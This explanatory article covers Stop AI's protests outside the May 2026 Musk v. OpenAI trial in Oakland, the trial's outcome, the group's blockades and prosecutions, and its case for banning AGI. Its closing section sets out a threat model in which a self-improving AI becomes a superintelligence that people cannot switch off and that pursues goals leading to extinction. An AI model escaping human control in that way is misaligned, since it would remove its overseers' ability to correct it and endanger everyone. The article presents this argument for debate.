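# The Stop AI protests outside the Musk v. OpenAI trial in Oakland, May 2026

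## What was the trial about, and why did it draw a crowd?

In May 2026, Stop AI and other activists called protests for noon on Tuesdays and Thursdays outside the Ronald V. Dellums Federal Building in Oakland, California. A jury there was hearing Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The protesters had no part in the case, but the trial had brought the press to one place for several weeks. Stop AI is a Bay Area group that uses nonviolent protest and blockades to seek a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence. The activists wanted an end to the AI race and objected to AI companies' use of artists' work.

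Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. Definitions vary, and Stop AI has its own. SecurityWeek reported that Musk told the jury AGI is AI "as smart as any human". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human in almost every field. News reports often conflate the two. KQED's *Are Elon Musk and OpenAI Fighting an AI Arms Race?* (2026), for instance, calls AGI "a futuristic superintelligent AI technology". The AI race is the competition among companies and states to build the most capable AI first.

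### From charity to company

Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. They worried about what might happen if one person or one profit-seeking company controlled advanced AI, according to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI CEO*. Musk gave $38 million over the first several years in quarterly donations, rent payments and Tesla cars.

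By 2017 the founders had concluded that donations would not pay for the researchers and computing power they needed to keep up with competitors. They began to discuss a for-profit arm but could not agree on who would run it. OpenAI's lawyers told the jury that Musk first demanded a majority stake, control of the board and the title of chief executive, and later proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla. He left the board in February 2018.

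OpenAI set up its first for-profit subsidiary the next year and capped investors' returns at 100 times what they put in. Microsoft invested $13 billion between 2019 and 2023. On 28 October 2025 OpenAI completed a larger restructuring, in which the subsidiary became a public benefit corporation. KQED's *How to Unscramble an Omelet in Silicon Valley* (2026) describes this as a for-profit company with a stated mission that it must by law consider, but need not put first. The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation. This change from nonprofit laboratory to company with investors is the for-profit conversion that Musk sued over.

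How much power the nonprofit kept is disputed. OpenAI (2026) told the court that the attorneys general of California and Delaware had reviewed the restructuring for more than a year before approving it, and that the final terms confirmed the nonprofit's control. Jill Horwitz, a law professor who studies charities, told KQED that the arrangement was "an enormous tail on a tiny dog", with the operating company as the tail. Bay City News also reported in Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging* that the two boards had the same members except for one person. That overlap makes it hard to picture the nonprofit overruling the business.

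### What Musk asked the court to do

Musk sued in a California state court in February 2024 and moved to federal court that August. He originally pleaded 26 claims. Just before the trial he dropped the ones alleging that Altman and Brockman had defrauded him personally, which left two claims against OpenAI and its leaders. He claimed breach of charitable trust, arguing that the defendants had betrayed the binding purpose attached to his donations, and unjust enrichment, arguing that they had profited unfairly by doing so. A third claim accused Microsoft of aiding and abetting the breach.

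OpenAI's lawyers answered that Musk had attached no conditions to his money, so there was no trust to enforce. They also argued that he had supported a for-profit arm while he expected to control it, and that he sued only after founding a rival, xAI, in 2023. Some lawyers with no stake in the case were also uneasy about the suit. A state's attorney general normally guards charitable assets, and Rose Chan Loui, who directs a centre on nonprofits at UCLA's law school, told KQED she wondered why a competitor should be allowed to bring such a case.

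The remedies changed three weeks before the trial. In January Musk had asked for money, to be paid to himself, while reserving the right to seek an injunction later. On 7 April Musk (2026), in *Plaintiff’s Amended Notice of Remedies*, gave up any payment to himself and listed five orders he would seek if he won:

- an injunction holding OpenAI to its founding commitments, including "safety-first AI development" and open research;
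- the removal of Altman from the nonprofit's board, and of Altman and Brockman as officers of the company;
- the surrender of both men's equity and other gains to the charity;
- the return to the charity of all other gains from the conversion, Microsoft's included;
- the unwinding of the conversion itself.

OpenAI called this a "legal ambush" and asked the judge not to allow it. When testimony on liability ended, she had not yet ruled on how far Musk could pursue the non-monetary orders.

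News reports put the money at stake at either $134 billion or $150 billion. KQED used both figures, printing $134 billion on the opening day and $150 billion after closing arguments. The lower figure comes from the January filing. Musk's expert, the economist C. Paul Wazzan, multiplied the value of OpenAI's for-profit business by the nonprofit's share, then by the portion he credited to Musk's contributions. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *The Trial of the Century* (2026) gives his ranges as $65.50 billion to $109.43 billion from OpenAI and $13.30 billion to $25.06 billion from Microsoft. Together they come to about $79 billion to $134 billion, the same range as in Bloomberg Law's *Musk Seeks Up to $134 Billion Damages From OpenAI, Microsoft* (2026).

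The higher figure, $150 billion, is harder to trace. It was circulating by April, when The Decoder's *Musk updates OpenAI lawsuit to redirect potential $150B in damages* drew on a Wall Street Journal report of the amended notice, but the notice itself contains no dollar amount. "Up to $134 billion" is the better description because it comes from a filing and a calculation that the other side could challenge.

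### Three weeks in court

Jury selection took place on Monday 27 April 2026, and opening statements followed on 28 April. Musk, the first witness, told the court, "It's not OK to steal a charity," according to Axios' *Elon gets his day in trial against OpenAI*. He finished testifying on 30 April. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, gave each party a fixed number of hours, and court staff tracked how much each had used. Jurors heard more than 20 witnesses over 11 days of testimony. The lawyers made their closing arguments on Thursday 14 May, and the jury began deliberating on Monday 18 May.

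Court sessions generally ran from 8 a.m. to 2 p.m., Monday to Thursday, according to *Musk v. Altman trial* (2026), a public notice from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In the notice, the court said it expected the trial to continue until about 21 May. A protest at noon on a Tuesday or Thursday therefore fell during a session, about two hours before lawyers, witnesses and reporters would leave for the day. Only four such dates in May came before the verdict: the 5th, 7th, 12th and 14th.

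The courtroom had thirty seats open to the public, with an overflow room for others, and people queued before dawn to get in. From 4 May anyone could also listen to a live audio stream, but the court broadcast no video and banned recording the audio. Television crews therefore had to film outside, where the lawyers also spoke to the press.

The trial drew interest partly because Musk is the world's richest person and the court had unsealed private messages and pages of Brockman's journal, including the question "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" The outcome also mattered to investors, because OpenAI, valued at $852 billion, was preparing to sell shares to the public and Musk wanted its corporate structure undone. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the nonprofit Institute for Law and AI, told KQED that with little federal regulation of AI in place, the trial was "sort of the fallback option"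 for checking the conduct of the leading companies.

That was a lot to hope for from a dispute about donations, but the hope helps explain why people with no interest in charity law turned up. Among them were the demonstrators whom The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) describes as "a regular presence" outside.

### What the judge kept out

The protesters' main subject was the danger of AI, which Gonzalez Rogers did not want argued in her courtroom. Musk's side had called Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard textbook on AI. On the morning of 30 April, before the jurors came in, the lawyers argued over what he could tell the jury. Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, wanted him to speak about the risk of human extinction. "We all could die because of AI," Molo said, as quoted in NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows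 Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios*. He tied this to the case by suggesting that OpenAI presents itself as trying to prevent such risks.

The judge replied that it was ironic for Musk to be building a company in the same field despite those risks. She suspected that plenty of people would not want to "put the future of humanity in Mr. Musk's hands" either. She acknowledged that there were risks, but said that none of this mattered to the claims and that she would not let the issue be exploited in her courtroom. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she said, nor on whether AI had damaged humanity. She allowed Russell to testify but barred the word "extinction" as prejudicial.

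Molo's argument had some force. OpenAI was accused of abandoning a safety mission, and jurors might judge that mission's importance differently if they knew what the founders had feared. But the claims depended on what the defendants had promised and what they did with the money. Whether AGI was extremely dangerous was a separate question from whether Musk's donations had created a trust, and a jury that had just heard about the end of humanity might have struggled to separate them.

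Musk still testified that he had "extreme concerns" about AI and that it would be smarter than any human as soon as the next year. The AI race also came up, mostly as evidence about motives. Microsoft's lawyer had Musk confirm that he sued only after forming xAI, and OpenAI's lawyers portrayed him as wanting to win the race himself.

Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's "chief futurist", testified that Musk told a staff meeting in 2018 that he was leaving to pursue AGI faster elsewhere. When Achiam, then a young safety researcher, told Musk that a race for AGI was an "unsafe proposition", Musk called him a "jackass", Local News Matters reported. Achiam's colleagues later gave him a small trophy with a golden jackass on it. The story hurt Musk's claim to be the safety-minded founder. But Achiam was not a neutral witness, since he admitted on cross-examination that he had held more than $10 million of OpenAI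 equity.

### A verdict about the calendar

The jury began deliberating at 8:30 a.m. on 18 May, and at 10:23 the courtroom deputy handed the judge a note. All nine jurors agreed that Musk had sued too late.

The statute of limitations gave Musk three years to sue after learning of the alleged breach. He filed the federal suit in August 2024, so his claims could survive only if he had learned of the breach after August 2021, according to MLex's *Jury will face eight questions to reach verdict in Musk v OpenAI* (2026). The deadline was the first issue on the verdict form, and a finding against Musk on it made the remaining questions unnecessary. The jurors found against him and never reached those questions, according to the legal newspaper Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The claim that Microsoft had aided the breach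 also failed because it depended on the claims against OpenAI.

The jury's verdict was advisory. Judges usually decide claims of this kind themselves, but Gonzalez Rogers had chosen to hear from a jury first. She adopted the verdict at once, saying that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported it, and dismissed the claims. This ended a hearing on remedies that had started that morning.

The court never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. James Rubinowitz, a lawyer who teaches a course on AI in litigation, wrote to Bay City News that "the jury never reached a single question this trial was supposed to answer." Both sides claimed more than the jury had found. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, told reporters that the finding confirmed the suit was a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", but the jurors had made no finding about Musk's motives. Musk complained of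 a "calendar technicality" in a post quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*, and insisted that Altman and Brockman had plainly stolen a charity, which the jurors had not decided either.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Molo planned to ask for permission to appeal right away, without waiting for the court to decide the claims and counterclaims that the judge had postponed.

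## Who are Stop AI, and what had they done before the trial?

When the Musk v. OpenAI trial opened, Stop AI was about two years old and best known for blocking OpenAI's doors. One of its founders had been missing for five months. Wynd Kaufmyn, one of its lead organisers, was awaiting trial in San Francisco on charges from a blockade of OpenAI's headquarters.

### Founders and members

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI in 2024, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, and the group grew out of a "No AGI" hashtag on social media. In a press release, Stop AI (2025) also named Derek Allen as a founder, and the host of the Consistently Candid podcast episode *Should we be engaging in civil disobedience to protest AGI development?* introduced Remmelt Ellen as one.

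Kirchner had worked as an electrical technician and a delivery driver. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher and critic of the movement, writes in Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* that Kirchner came from Seattle and spent four months in a homeless shelter. Reichstadter, a jeweller with a degree in physics and mathematics, was already an experienced protester. In June 2022 he climbed a bridge in Washington after the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade, the ruling that had protected abortion rights. He told KQED that he had left two teenage children in Miami to join the campaign against AI.

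Kaufmyn taught computer science at City College of San Francisco for more than 40 years. She had also protested for decades, including against nuclear weapons and US policy in Central America, according to the Israeli news site ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* (2026) ("First in the World").

Stop AI had four full-time members in Oakland and about 15 part-time volunteers around the Bay Area, according to a count by The Register that Weiss-Blatt cites. The group was based in the city where Musk's case came to trial, and most of its core members had once shared a house in West Oakland.

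Before Stop AI existed, Kirchner organised protests under the No AGI name. He held one outside OpenAI on 12 February 2024 with PauseAI US, which campaigns for a temporary halt to developing more capable AI. PauseAI US vets signs at its events for anything that could suggest violence, even a picture of blood, and assigns a volunteer to make sure nobody obstructs the sidewalk, according to *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Stop AI, by contrast, made obstruction its main tactic.

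### Blocking OpenAI's doors

Nonviolent direct action means physical but peaceful obstruction, such as blocking a door, by people who act openly and accept arrest. Stop AI modeled itself on Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil, climate groups that had used the approach in Britain. Stop AI wrote on its website that "non-violent resistance is the only answer," as quoted in UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026).

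A blockade can obstruct a company's work, and the arrests and trials that follow can draw attention. The organisers differed on how much it could achieve. Announcing a sit-in for 21 October 2024, the group claimed that it "could very easily stop" the development of AGI if a few people kept barricading AI companies' offices and data centres. The organiser who posted the announcement online, in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, said that a small group could be "a thorn in OpenAI's side" and raise public attention, but that stopping AI would take many communities acting together. This more modest claim is easier to believe, because programmers can work from home and a handful of people cannot sit in front of every data centre.

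On an event page, Stop AI listed three actions from 2024 that led to charges against Kirchner and Reichstadter. They blocked the road outside an OpenAI office on Third Street in San Francisco on 12 September, and the entrance to another office, on Florida Street, on 24 September and 21 October.

The blockade that eventually led to someone being jailed took place on 22 February 2025 at OpenAI's headquarters on Third Street. Kirchner announced through a bullhorn that the group was going to lock the doors. Reichstadter claimed a "right of necessity" to stop an imminent threat, then chained and locked the front door. He, Kaufmyn and others sat down in front of it.

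OpenAI called 911. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors* (2026), officers told the protesters that they were on private property and could continue if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk. The protesters refused. The police detained several of them and cut the chain. It was a Saturday and the offices were closed, KQED reported, so the blockade probably kept few people from working.

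Stop AI also held ordinary pickets. Weiss-Blatt lists five protests outside OpenAI in 2025, the first on 10 January. In a press release, the group promised that the one on 25 July, a Friday, would be a peaceful two-hour afternoon protest. That autumn Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside the offices of Anthropic, another leading AI company, demanding that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, meet him and call for an end to the technology's development. He stopped after 30 days without a response because his "body was beginning to shut down", he told Gazetteer SF (*A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*).

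### Charges, delays and a subpoena

The district attorney charged the blockaders with misdemeanours, which are lesser crimes than felonies. Kaufmyn faced four charges and up to a year in jail:

- interfering with a business;
- trespassing with intent to interfere with a business;
- unlawful assembly;
- refusing to disperse at a riot.

The word "riot" is misleading here because the same section of California's penal code also covers unlawful assemblies, and the prosecutors describe no violence in their summary of 22 February.

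Kirchner and Reichstadter were due to stand trial on 6 January 2025 for the 2024 blockades, but the group expected a postponement. Weiss-Blatt writes that they did go on trial that day, and that a jury trial of Kirchner, Reichstadter, Allen and Kaufmyn began on 20 October 2025. Neither trial can have got far, because KQED found Kirchner, Reichstadter and Kaufmyn still awaiting trial that December. Levy (2025) reported for the radio station KALW, in *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins*, that a hearing on 21 November only set a new date, 5 December. The court then moved the trial to 29 January 2026, and that date passed too.

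On 4 December 2025, Reichstadter returned to OpenAI's headquarters despite a judge's order to stay away. He had announced his plan on X the day before. Police arrested him, and he was still in the county jail without bond on 5 December.

The case had made national news by then. On 3 November Sam Altman was on stage at a San Francisco theatre with the basketball coach Steve Kerr when a man climbed up and announced that he had a subpoena, a legal order to appear as a witness. *Sam Altman Gets Served Subpoena Live Onstage* reports that the audience booed, the man left under escort and Altman did not take the document. Stop AI claimed responsibility, although the man was an investigator from the city's Public Defender's Office. He chose the theatre because earlier attempts to serve Altman at OpenAI's headquarters and through its online portal had failed.

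Reichstadter said the defence wanted Altman to testify that he was "consciously endangering the existence of humanity". Altman's lawyers asked the court to throw out the subpoena. Judge Maria Evangelista left the decision to whoever would preside over the trial, and the court threw out the subpoena in December.

### The necessity defence

The defendants admitted that they had blocked the doors. Their plan was to plead necessity, a defence that excuses a crime committed to prevent a more serious harm. Someone who breaks into a cabin to survive a blizzard might use it. In California the burden of proof lies with the defendant, who has to show that several things were probably true:

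1. There was an emergency, in which someone faced serious and imminent harm.
2. The defendant had no adequate lawful way to prevent that harm.
3. The crime did not create a greater danger than the one the defendant was trying to avert.
4. The defendant really believed that the act was necessary, and a reasonable person in the same position would have believed it too.

The defendant must also not have done much to cause the emergency. A judge can keep the defence from the jury if there is too little evidence for any one of these points.

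The necessity defence suited Stop AI whether or not it was likely to succeed. In an ordinary trespassing case, the dangers of AI are irrelevant because the jury only needs to know who sat where and whether the police told them to leave. If the defendant pleads necessity, the danger becomes a central issue and the defence can call experts on it. KQED reported that the defendants were going to court to raise awareness rather than to prove their innocence. The group said that this would be the "first time in human history" that a jury of ordinary people considered whether AI threatened them with extinction. Kaufmyn guessed that her trial would take about ten days if the judge allowed the defence and less if not.

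The argument was strongest on the balance of harms, since a locked door on a Saturday does very little harm compared with everyone dying. The defendants could also show that others had warned of the danger. They often cited Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who has put the chance that AI could "wipe us out" at 20%. Altman himself had described the worst case as "lights out for all of us".

The requirement of an emergency was much harder to meet. Kaufmyn told reporters in November 2025 that there was "a credible risk of human extinction within the next one to three years". Even if she was right, a risk spread over years is less immediate than a blizzard. The AI that the group feared did not yet exist in February 2025, and experts disagreed about how dangerous it would be. Reichstadter answered that AI companies were pushing humanity towards the edge of a cliff and "no one knows how close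 that edge is". This is a serious argument for precaution, and a legislature could act on it, but it fits poorly with a defence meant for people who have no time to do anything else.

The defendants also had lawful alternatives, including one the police had offered them a few feet away. They could reply that picketing and lobbying had not stopped anyone from building AGI, but a court that accepted this would have to excuse almost anyone who broke the law after failing to persuade the public.

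It was also unclear how the blockade would have prevented the harm. The organiser said in 2024 that a small group could be a nuisance and attract attention. The attention drawn by one padlock might lead to a law, and the law might stop AGI, but that is a long chain of events.

Another reason for a judge to be wary is that if the harm to be averted is human extinction, nearly any crime is the lesser harm, including a violent one. Stop AI ruled out violence on principle, but weighing the harms would not have led it to that rule.

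### Kirchner's disappearance

In November 2025 one of the founders, Kirchner, seemed to give up that principle. In a statement on 22 November, which Weiss-Blatt reprints, the group said that he had assaulted a member who refused to give him access to its funds. It said that he had also made statements "renouncing nonviolence", and that the victim feared he might get a weapon and use it against employees of AI companies. The group kept him from the money, told the police about its concerns and expelled him. When members met him later on the day of the assault, he accepted responsibility and agreed to acknowledge publicly what he had done. They were still in contact with him on the evening of 20 November.

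Kirchner was due on the courthouse steps the next morning for a press conference with his co-defendants. Members found his home in West Oakland unlocked and empty. Ellen said he had left his phone and laptop behind. He also missed that day's hearing, and Evangelista issued a warrant for his arrest. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices and told employees to take off their badges when they left the building.

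The group said it knew of no specific threat and had not thought Kirchner an immediate danger. But callers told the police that he had threatened to go to OpenAI's offices and "murder people", according to a San Francisco Standard report that Weiss-Blatt quotes, and the police warned that he might be armed. Gazetteer SF later wrote that he vanished in December, after the police warning, but the missed hearing and the group's statement both suggest that he vanished on 21 November.

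No one in Stop AI had seen him by the time Kaufmyn's trial opened in 2026. At a press conference that morning she turned to the livestream camera and said, "Sam, if you're watching this, please reach out to us."

After the assault, Stop AI said that it was "deeply committed to nonviolence" and wished no harm on anyone, including AI developers. Weiss-Blatt partly blames the group's own rhetoric. She quotes a September 2024 post in which Reichstadter wrote that if society took precautions in proportion to the danger, many AGI developers "would have a bullet put through their head". She thinks constant talk of imminent doom can radicalise vulnerable people. One case cannot prove that, and the people who reported Kirchner to the police shared his beliefs about AI. Still, Reichstadter's post is hard to reconcile with the group's statement that it wished no harm on anyone.

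On 10 April 2026, less than four weeks before the first noon protest in Oakland, someone tried to firebomb Altman's home in San Francisco. The suspect, 20-year-old Daniel Moreno-Gama, also allegedly tried to smash the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair. Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) reported that Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned the violence and said he had never been a member.

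Matthew Hall, also known as Yakko, was Stop AI's interim leader in November 2025. By April 2026 the group had five co-leaders, according to Fortune, and said it had removed both Kirchner and Reichstadter the year before. But Reichstadter spoke at Kaufmyn's press conference on the day her trial opened, and Gazetteer SF described him as "currently affiliated" with the group.

### Kaufmyn's trial

Kaufmyn was the first member of Stop AI to stand trial in San Francisco. Her trial was under way by 2 June 2026, and the San Francisco District Attorney announced the verdict on 9 June. She guessed the trial would last ten days at most, so it probably began after the Musk verdict of 18 May, though it might have overlapped with the last noon protests called for May. During the Musk trial, she was still a defendant facing up to a year in jail.

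Altman does not seem to have testified, although Kaufmyn had hoped to subpoena him again. Her side called Stuart Russell, who had been Musk's witness in Oakland a few weeks earlier. NTD reported that Gonzalez Rogers had limited his testimony there to "the risks I've found credible". Russell's appearance in San Francisco suggests that the judge there, Michael Begert, admitted at least some evidence about the dangers of AI, because Russell would have had little other relevant testimony to give in a case about a chained door.

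It is less clear how far Begert allowed the necessity defence. Gazetteer SF did not report whether he told the jurors that they could acquit Kaufmyn on the ground of necessity. According to ynet, the jury was not convinced that her fears justified breaking the law. That implies that the jurors considered the defence and rejected it, but ynet relied partly on other outlets' reports.

The jury found her guilty on all four counts. She had expected better after Russell's testimony. "It really made me disappointed in humans," she said, as quoted in Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. District Attorney Brooke Jenkins said the jury had rejected the idea that protesters may "endanger public safety as a means to an end". That overstates a case in which, by her office's own account, people chained a door and would not move a few feet. Begert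 dismissed the charge of interfering with a business "because of first amendment issues", according to Kaufmyn's lawyer, Rose Mishaan.

Begert sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail, of which she would serve seven because each day in custody counted as two. She also had to pay fines and fees, or work them off with 128 hours of community service, and stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. Mishaan planned to challenge the stay-away order.

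Kaufmyn, by then 69, went to jail on 14 August 2026. She is the first person known to have served a sentence for an anti-AI protest. IBTimes UK's *Regain Your Humanity* (2026) reports that she is believed to be the first person jailed for one, but Reichstadter had been in jail in December 2025 after his arrest outside OpenAI.

### From the doorway to the plaza

The Oakland protesters did not block the courthouse entrance. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* describes them as peaceful, chanting and waving signs outside. Police had given Stop AI roughly this option in February 2025, when they told its members to move to the sidewalk. Protesters in a public place have much stronger legal protection than people who chain a company's door, but they give up the disruption and the arrests that might attract reporters. This mattered little in Oakland, because reporters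 were already there. When Kaufmyn's own trial opened in San Francisco, Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet at the press conference.

Stop AI does not appear to have explained why it chose a lawful protest. The closest it came was after Kaufmyn's conviction, when she said the group was turning its attention from AI executives to the legislators in San Francisco's City Hall because "they're the ones that need to stop those companies". But she was explaining the change of target, and she did not mention Oakland or renounce blockades.

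Stop AI may have had other reasons to avoid obstruction. A new arrest could have hurt Kaufmyn just before her trial, and obstruction would have looked worse so soon after the attack on Altman's home. Blocking the courthouse would also have made little sense, since it would have delayed a lawsuit against OpenAI. Picketing may not have been a change of policy, because the group had been picketing OpenAI since at least January 2025.

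## What happened outside the courthouse?

Protesters were outside the Oakland courthouse on the first and last days of the trial, both Mondays, and Stop AI was there for the verdict. The noon protests, however, were on Tuesdays and Thursdays, and most of what is known about them comes from the organisers' own announcement.

### The noon schedule

The organisers called noon protests for every Tuesday and Thursday in May, eight days in all: the 5th, 7th, 12th, 14th, 19th, 21st, 26th and 28th. The trial covered four of those days, and would have covered six if it had run as long as the court expected.

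The organisers do not appear to have explained why they chose noon. The court was still in session, so it was an odd time if they wanted to confront anyone from the trial. It was a better time to reach television crews, who had little to film until the lawyers came out, and people who worked nearby, who would have been on their lunch break.

It is also unclear what they asked people to bring. The closest guide is Stop AI's call for supporters to come to Wynd Kaufmyn's trial in San Francisco on 1 June, which appears in Fong's *Articles ~ Petitions + June Execution Petitions ~ Events* (2026), a list of Bay Area protests. The group asked people to "wear red or come with signs" and promised a sign-making station and a table where they could leave their signs during the hearing.

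Stop AI seems to have used the same colour in Oakland. In the Guardian, Dara Kerr described red "STOP AI" banners outside the courthouse, along with Musk billboards.

### Before the noon protests

Activists planned a protest against both Musk and Altman for the first day of the trial, under the slogan "Everyone sucks here". Without the slogan, people protesting against OpenAI could have looked like supporters of Musk, who was asking the court to undo OpenAI's restructuring but also owned a rival AI company.

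KTVU's *Protestors rally, as 9 jurors selected in Musk v. Altman and OpenAI* reported that protesters gathered outside the courthouse on 27 April, while the judge pushed to finish choosing a jury before Tuesday's opening statements. Vásquez's *Musk OpenAI Trial* (2026), an Associated Press photograph from the same day, shows protesters giving interviews outside the court. The caption does not name their group, so they may have been from "Everyone sucks here", Stop AI or neither.

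On the following Monday, 4 May, when Musk was not in court, the scene outside was "noticeably calmer, with fewer protesters and smaller crowds", Wang (2026) reported in *Musk v. Altman live updates* for the television station ABC7. The organisers' first noon protest was due the next day, as the initial excitement was wearing off.

The protesters had also just missed the testimony closest to their own concerns, which Stuart Russell gave to the jury that Monday. He was barred from discussing extinction, but he listed other dangers, including job losses, misinformation and chatbot users who spiral into psychosis. He also said the "winner take all" struggle over AI was itself a threat to humanity, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC7.

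### The four dates before the verdict

No known photograph or news report documents a noon protest on 5, 7 or 12 May. Protesters may well have come, since The Philadelphia Inquirer called demonstrators a regular presence at the trial, but that description does not show that anyone was there at noon on those days.

Events inside the courthouse on those days are much clearer. On Tuesday 5 May, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that during a meeting about control of the company he had thought Musk was going to hit him.

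On Thursday 7 May the jury heard from a former OpenAI employee who had worked on safety, a board member who had voted to fire Altman, and an expert on nonprofits. All three suggested that the company was not properly fulfilling its mission, according to a Bay City News report in The Mendocino Voice. Their testimony was useful to anyone protesting against OpenAI, but public interest was low, and the queue for courtroom seats that morning was the shortest of the trial so far. This suggests that fewer passers-by and spectators were around to see a protest, though it does not prove that the plaza was empty at noon.

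Of the four dates, protesters were probably most likely to find a reporter on Tuesday 12 May, when Altman testified, and Thursday 14 May, the day of closing arguments. OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) covered Altman's testimony, and a senior editor from KQED contributed to the story from Oakland.

There is some evidence of a protest on 14 May. Thairath Online's *Anti-AI Protesters Gather Outside U.S. Federal Court Ahead of Elon Musks Lawsuit* (2026) described a rally of labour groups, climate and environmental campaigners, and technology activists outside the courthouse. The Thai outlet dated the rally to 15 May, but published the story at 9:08 that morning in Thailand, which was 7:08 p.m. on 14 May in Oakland. The rally must have taken place by then.

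The 14th is the most likely date, though a day or two earlier is possible. The article describes the trial as under way but then says that the jury trial would begin on Monday, when in fact the jury began deliberating. That mistake would be easy to make on the 14th, when the lawyers had finished and the jurors were due back after the weekend.

The speakers objected to AI's effects on work, health care and the environment. Representatives of nurses and unions warned that unregulated AI could reduce the role of human judgment in hospitals and workplaces and make them less safe. Others worried that AI would replace workers, or that data centres would add to pollution and strain energy supplies.

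This may have been the noon protest, or equally a separate rally by other people who had seen the cameras there. The date probably matches, and Stop AI and other activists had called the protests jointly. But Thairath Online gave no time of day, named no organisation, and did not mention extinction, an AI race or artists' work. If this was the noon protest, the Thai report left out both demands the organisers had announced.

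### Verdict day

The clearest evidence of Stop AI's presence is from 18 May. A photograph by Cull (2026) for the agency Snappr News shows people speaking to the press outside the courthouse, and the caption identifies them as Stop AI protesters. Another of his photographs shows an unnamed protester doing the same. Neither caption records what they said.

Pictures that Snappr News (2026) published from that day also show OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, and its spokesperson, Sam Singer, addressing reporters outside the courthouse. Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff made a statement there as well.

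Stop AI came on a Monday, which was not on its protest schedule. Nobody could have known that the jury would deliberate for less than two hours, so the protesters had either planned to be there when deliberations began or hurried over after hearing the result.

One Fair Wage, which represents nearly 300,000 workers across the United States, was also outside that day. Levy reported for KALW in *As the Musk v. Altman trial wraps up* (2026) that the group was campaigning for a minimum wage of $30 an hour by 2030. It had just got a measure onto the November ballot in Berkeley and was collecting signatures in other cities in Alameda County, which includes Oakland.

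The campaign had little to do with AI. Simone Harper, who manages the group's operations in Northern California, pointed out that many workers at Musk's Tesla plant in Fremont earned less than $30 an hour. But she was open about using the trial for publicity. She saw "no reason that this should get so much attention" when tipped workers fighting for a fair wage got none. Stop AI and its allies had also come for publicity, although their cause was closer to the subject of the trial.

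### A group with a similar name

Because the organisers demanded an end to the AI race, they are easy to confuse with Stop the AI Race, a separate group that had also held a march in San Francisco. San Francisco Download (2026), a local news site, described that group's demand as narrower and "arguably more negotiable" than that of Stop AI, which the site said wanted to end the AI industry entirely. Individual supporters may have gone to both groups' events, but no known evidence places Stop the AI Race at the Oakland protests, and the shared phrase does not show that it helped to organise the noon protests.

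### After the verdict

Four of the announced dates were still to come when the case ended. There is no known record of a protest on any of them, but reporters had little reason to return to the plaza after the trial. The noon protests are also missing from Fong's list for 30 May to 4 June. This is weak evidence about whether the May dates went ahead, because the organisers had only called the protests for May. By then Stop AI was asking its supporters to come to Kaufmyn's trial across the bay.

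### How many people came

No one appears to have published a count for any of the noon protests. Wang reported "fewer protesters" on 4 May than the week before, but gave no figure for either.

Stop AI's other events give a rough idea of how many people the group could bring by itself. Its event page for an earlier protest at OpenAI listed 23 people as going, though people who sign up do not always come. Gazetteer SF reported that about 20 members attended the press conference before Kaufmyn's trial, an important day for the group because one of its lead organisers faced jail. A routine weekday protest in Oakland probably drew no more members than that. Total turnout could have been higher if unions or climate groups joined in, as they may have done on 14 May.

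## What did they mean by ending the AI race, and does the argument hold?

Stop AI uses "end the AI race" to mean that the companies should stop for good, not just slow down together. No known report records what its members said in Oakland about the race, so the best guide is the proposal Stop AI wrote in August 2024 and last edited in February 2025, and the notices for its earlier protests.

### The case for a ban

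Stop AI's argument has four steps:

1. AI companies are trying to build AGI. Once an AI can do AI research better than the best human experts, it could redesign itself and quickly become a superintelligence that people could not switch off.
2. No experiment can show that such a system will stay safe forever. It might come to want something that leads to human extinction, much as humans have driven less intelligent species extinct.
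3. Competition pushes developers to press on and cut corners.
4. Extinction is permanent, so developers should have to prove that AGI is safe before they build it. They cannot, so governments must close the companies and ban AGI permanently.

Stop AI hardly argues for the claim about competition, although it was the one in the Oakland slogan. The conclusion does not strictly need that claim, because if nobody can prove AGI safe, even a single careful company with no rivals should not build it. Competition matters because it explains why people who fear AGI keep building it, and so why Stop AI looks to governments to stop them.

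The claim about self-improvement is a forecast, and parts of the industry now take it seriously. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without human understanding, and that it would be dangerous for any company to let it. But he does not think disaster follows, and believes that careful training, testing and regulation can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Stop AI also asserts more than it argues when it calls AI safety "an illusion".

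### What the ban would cover

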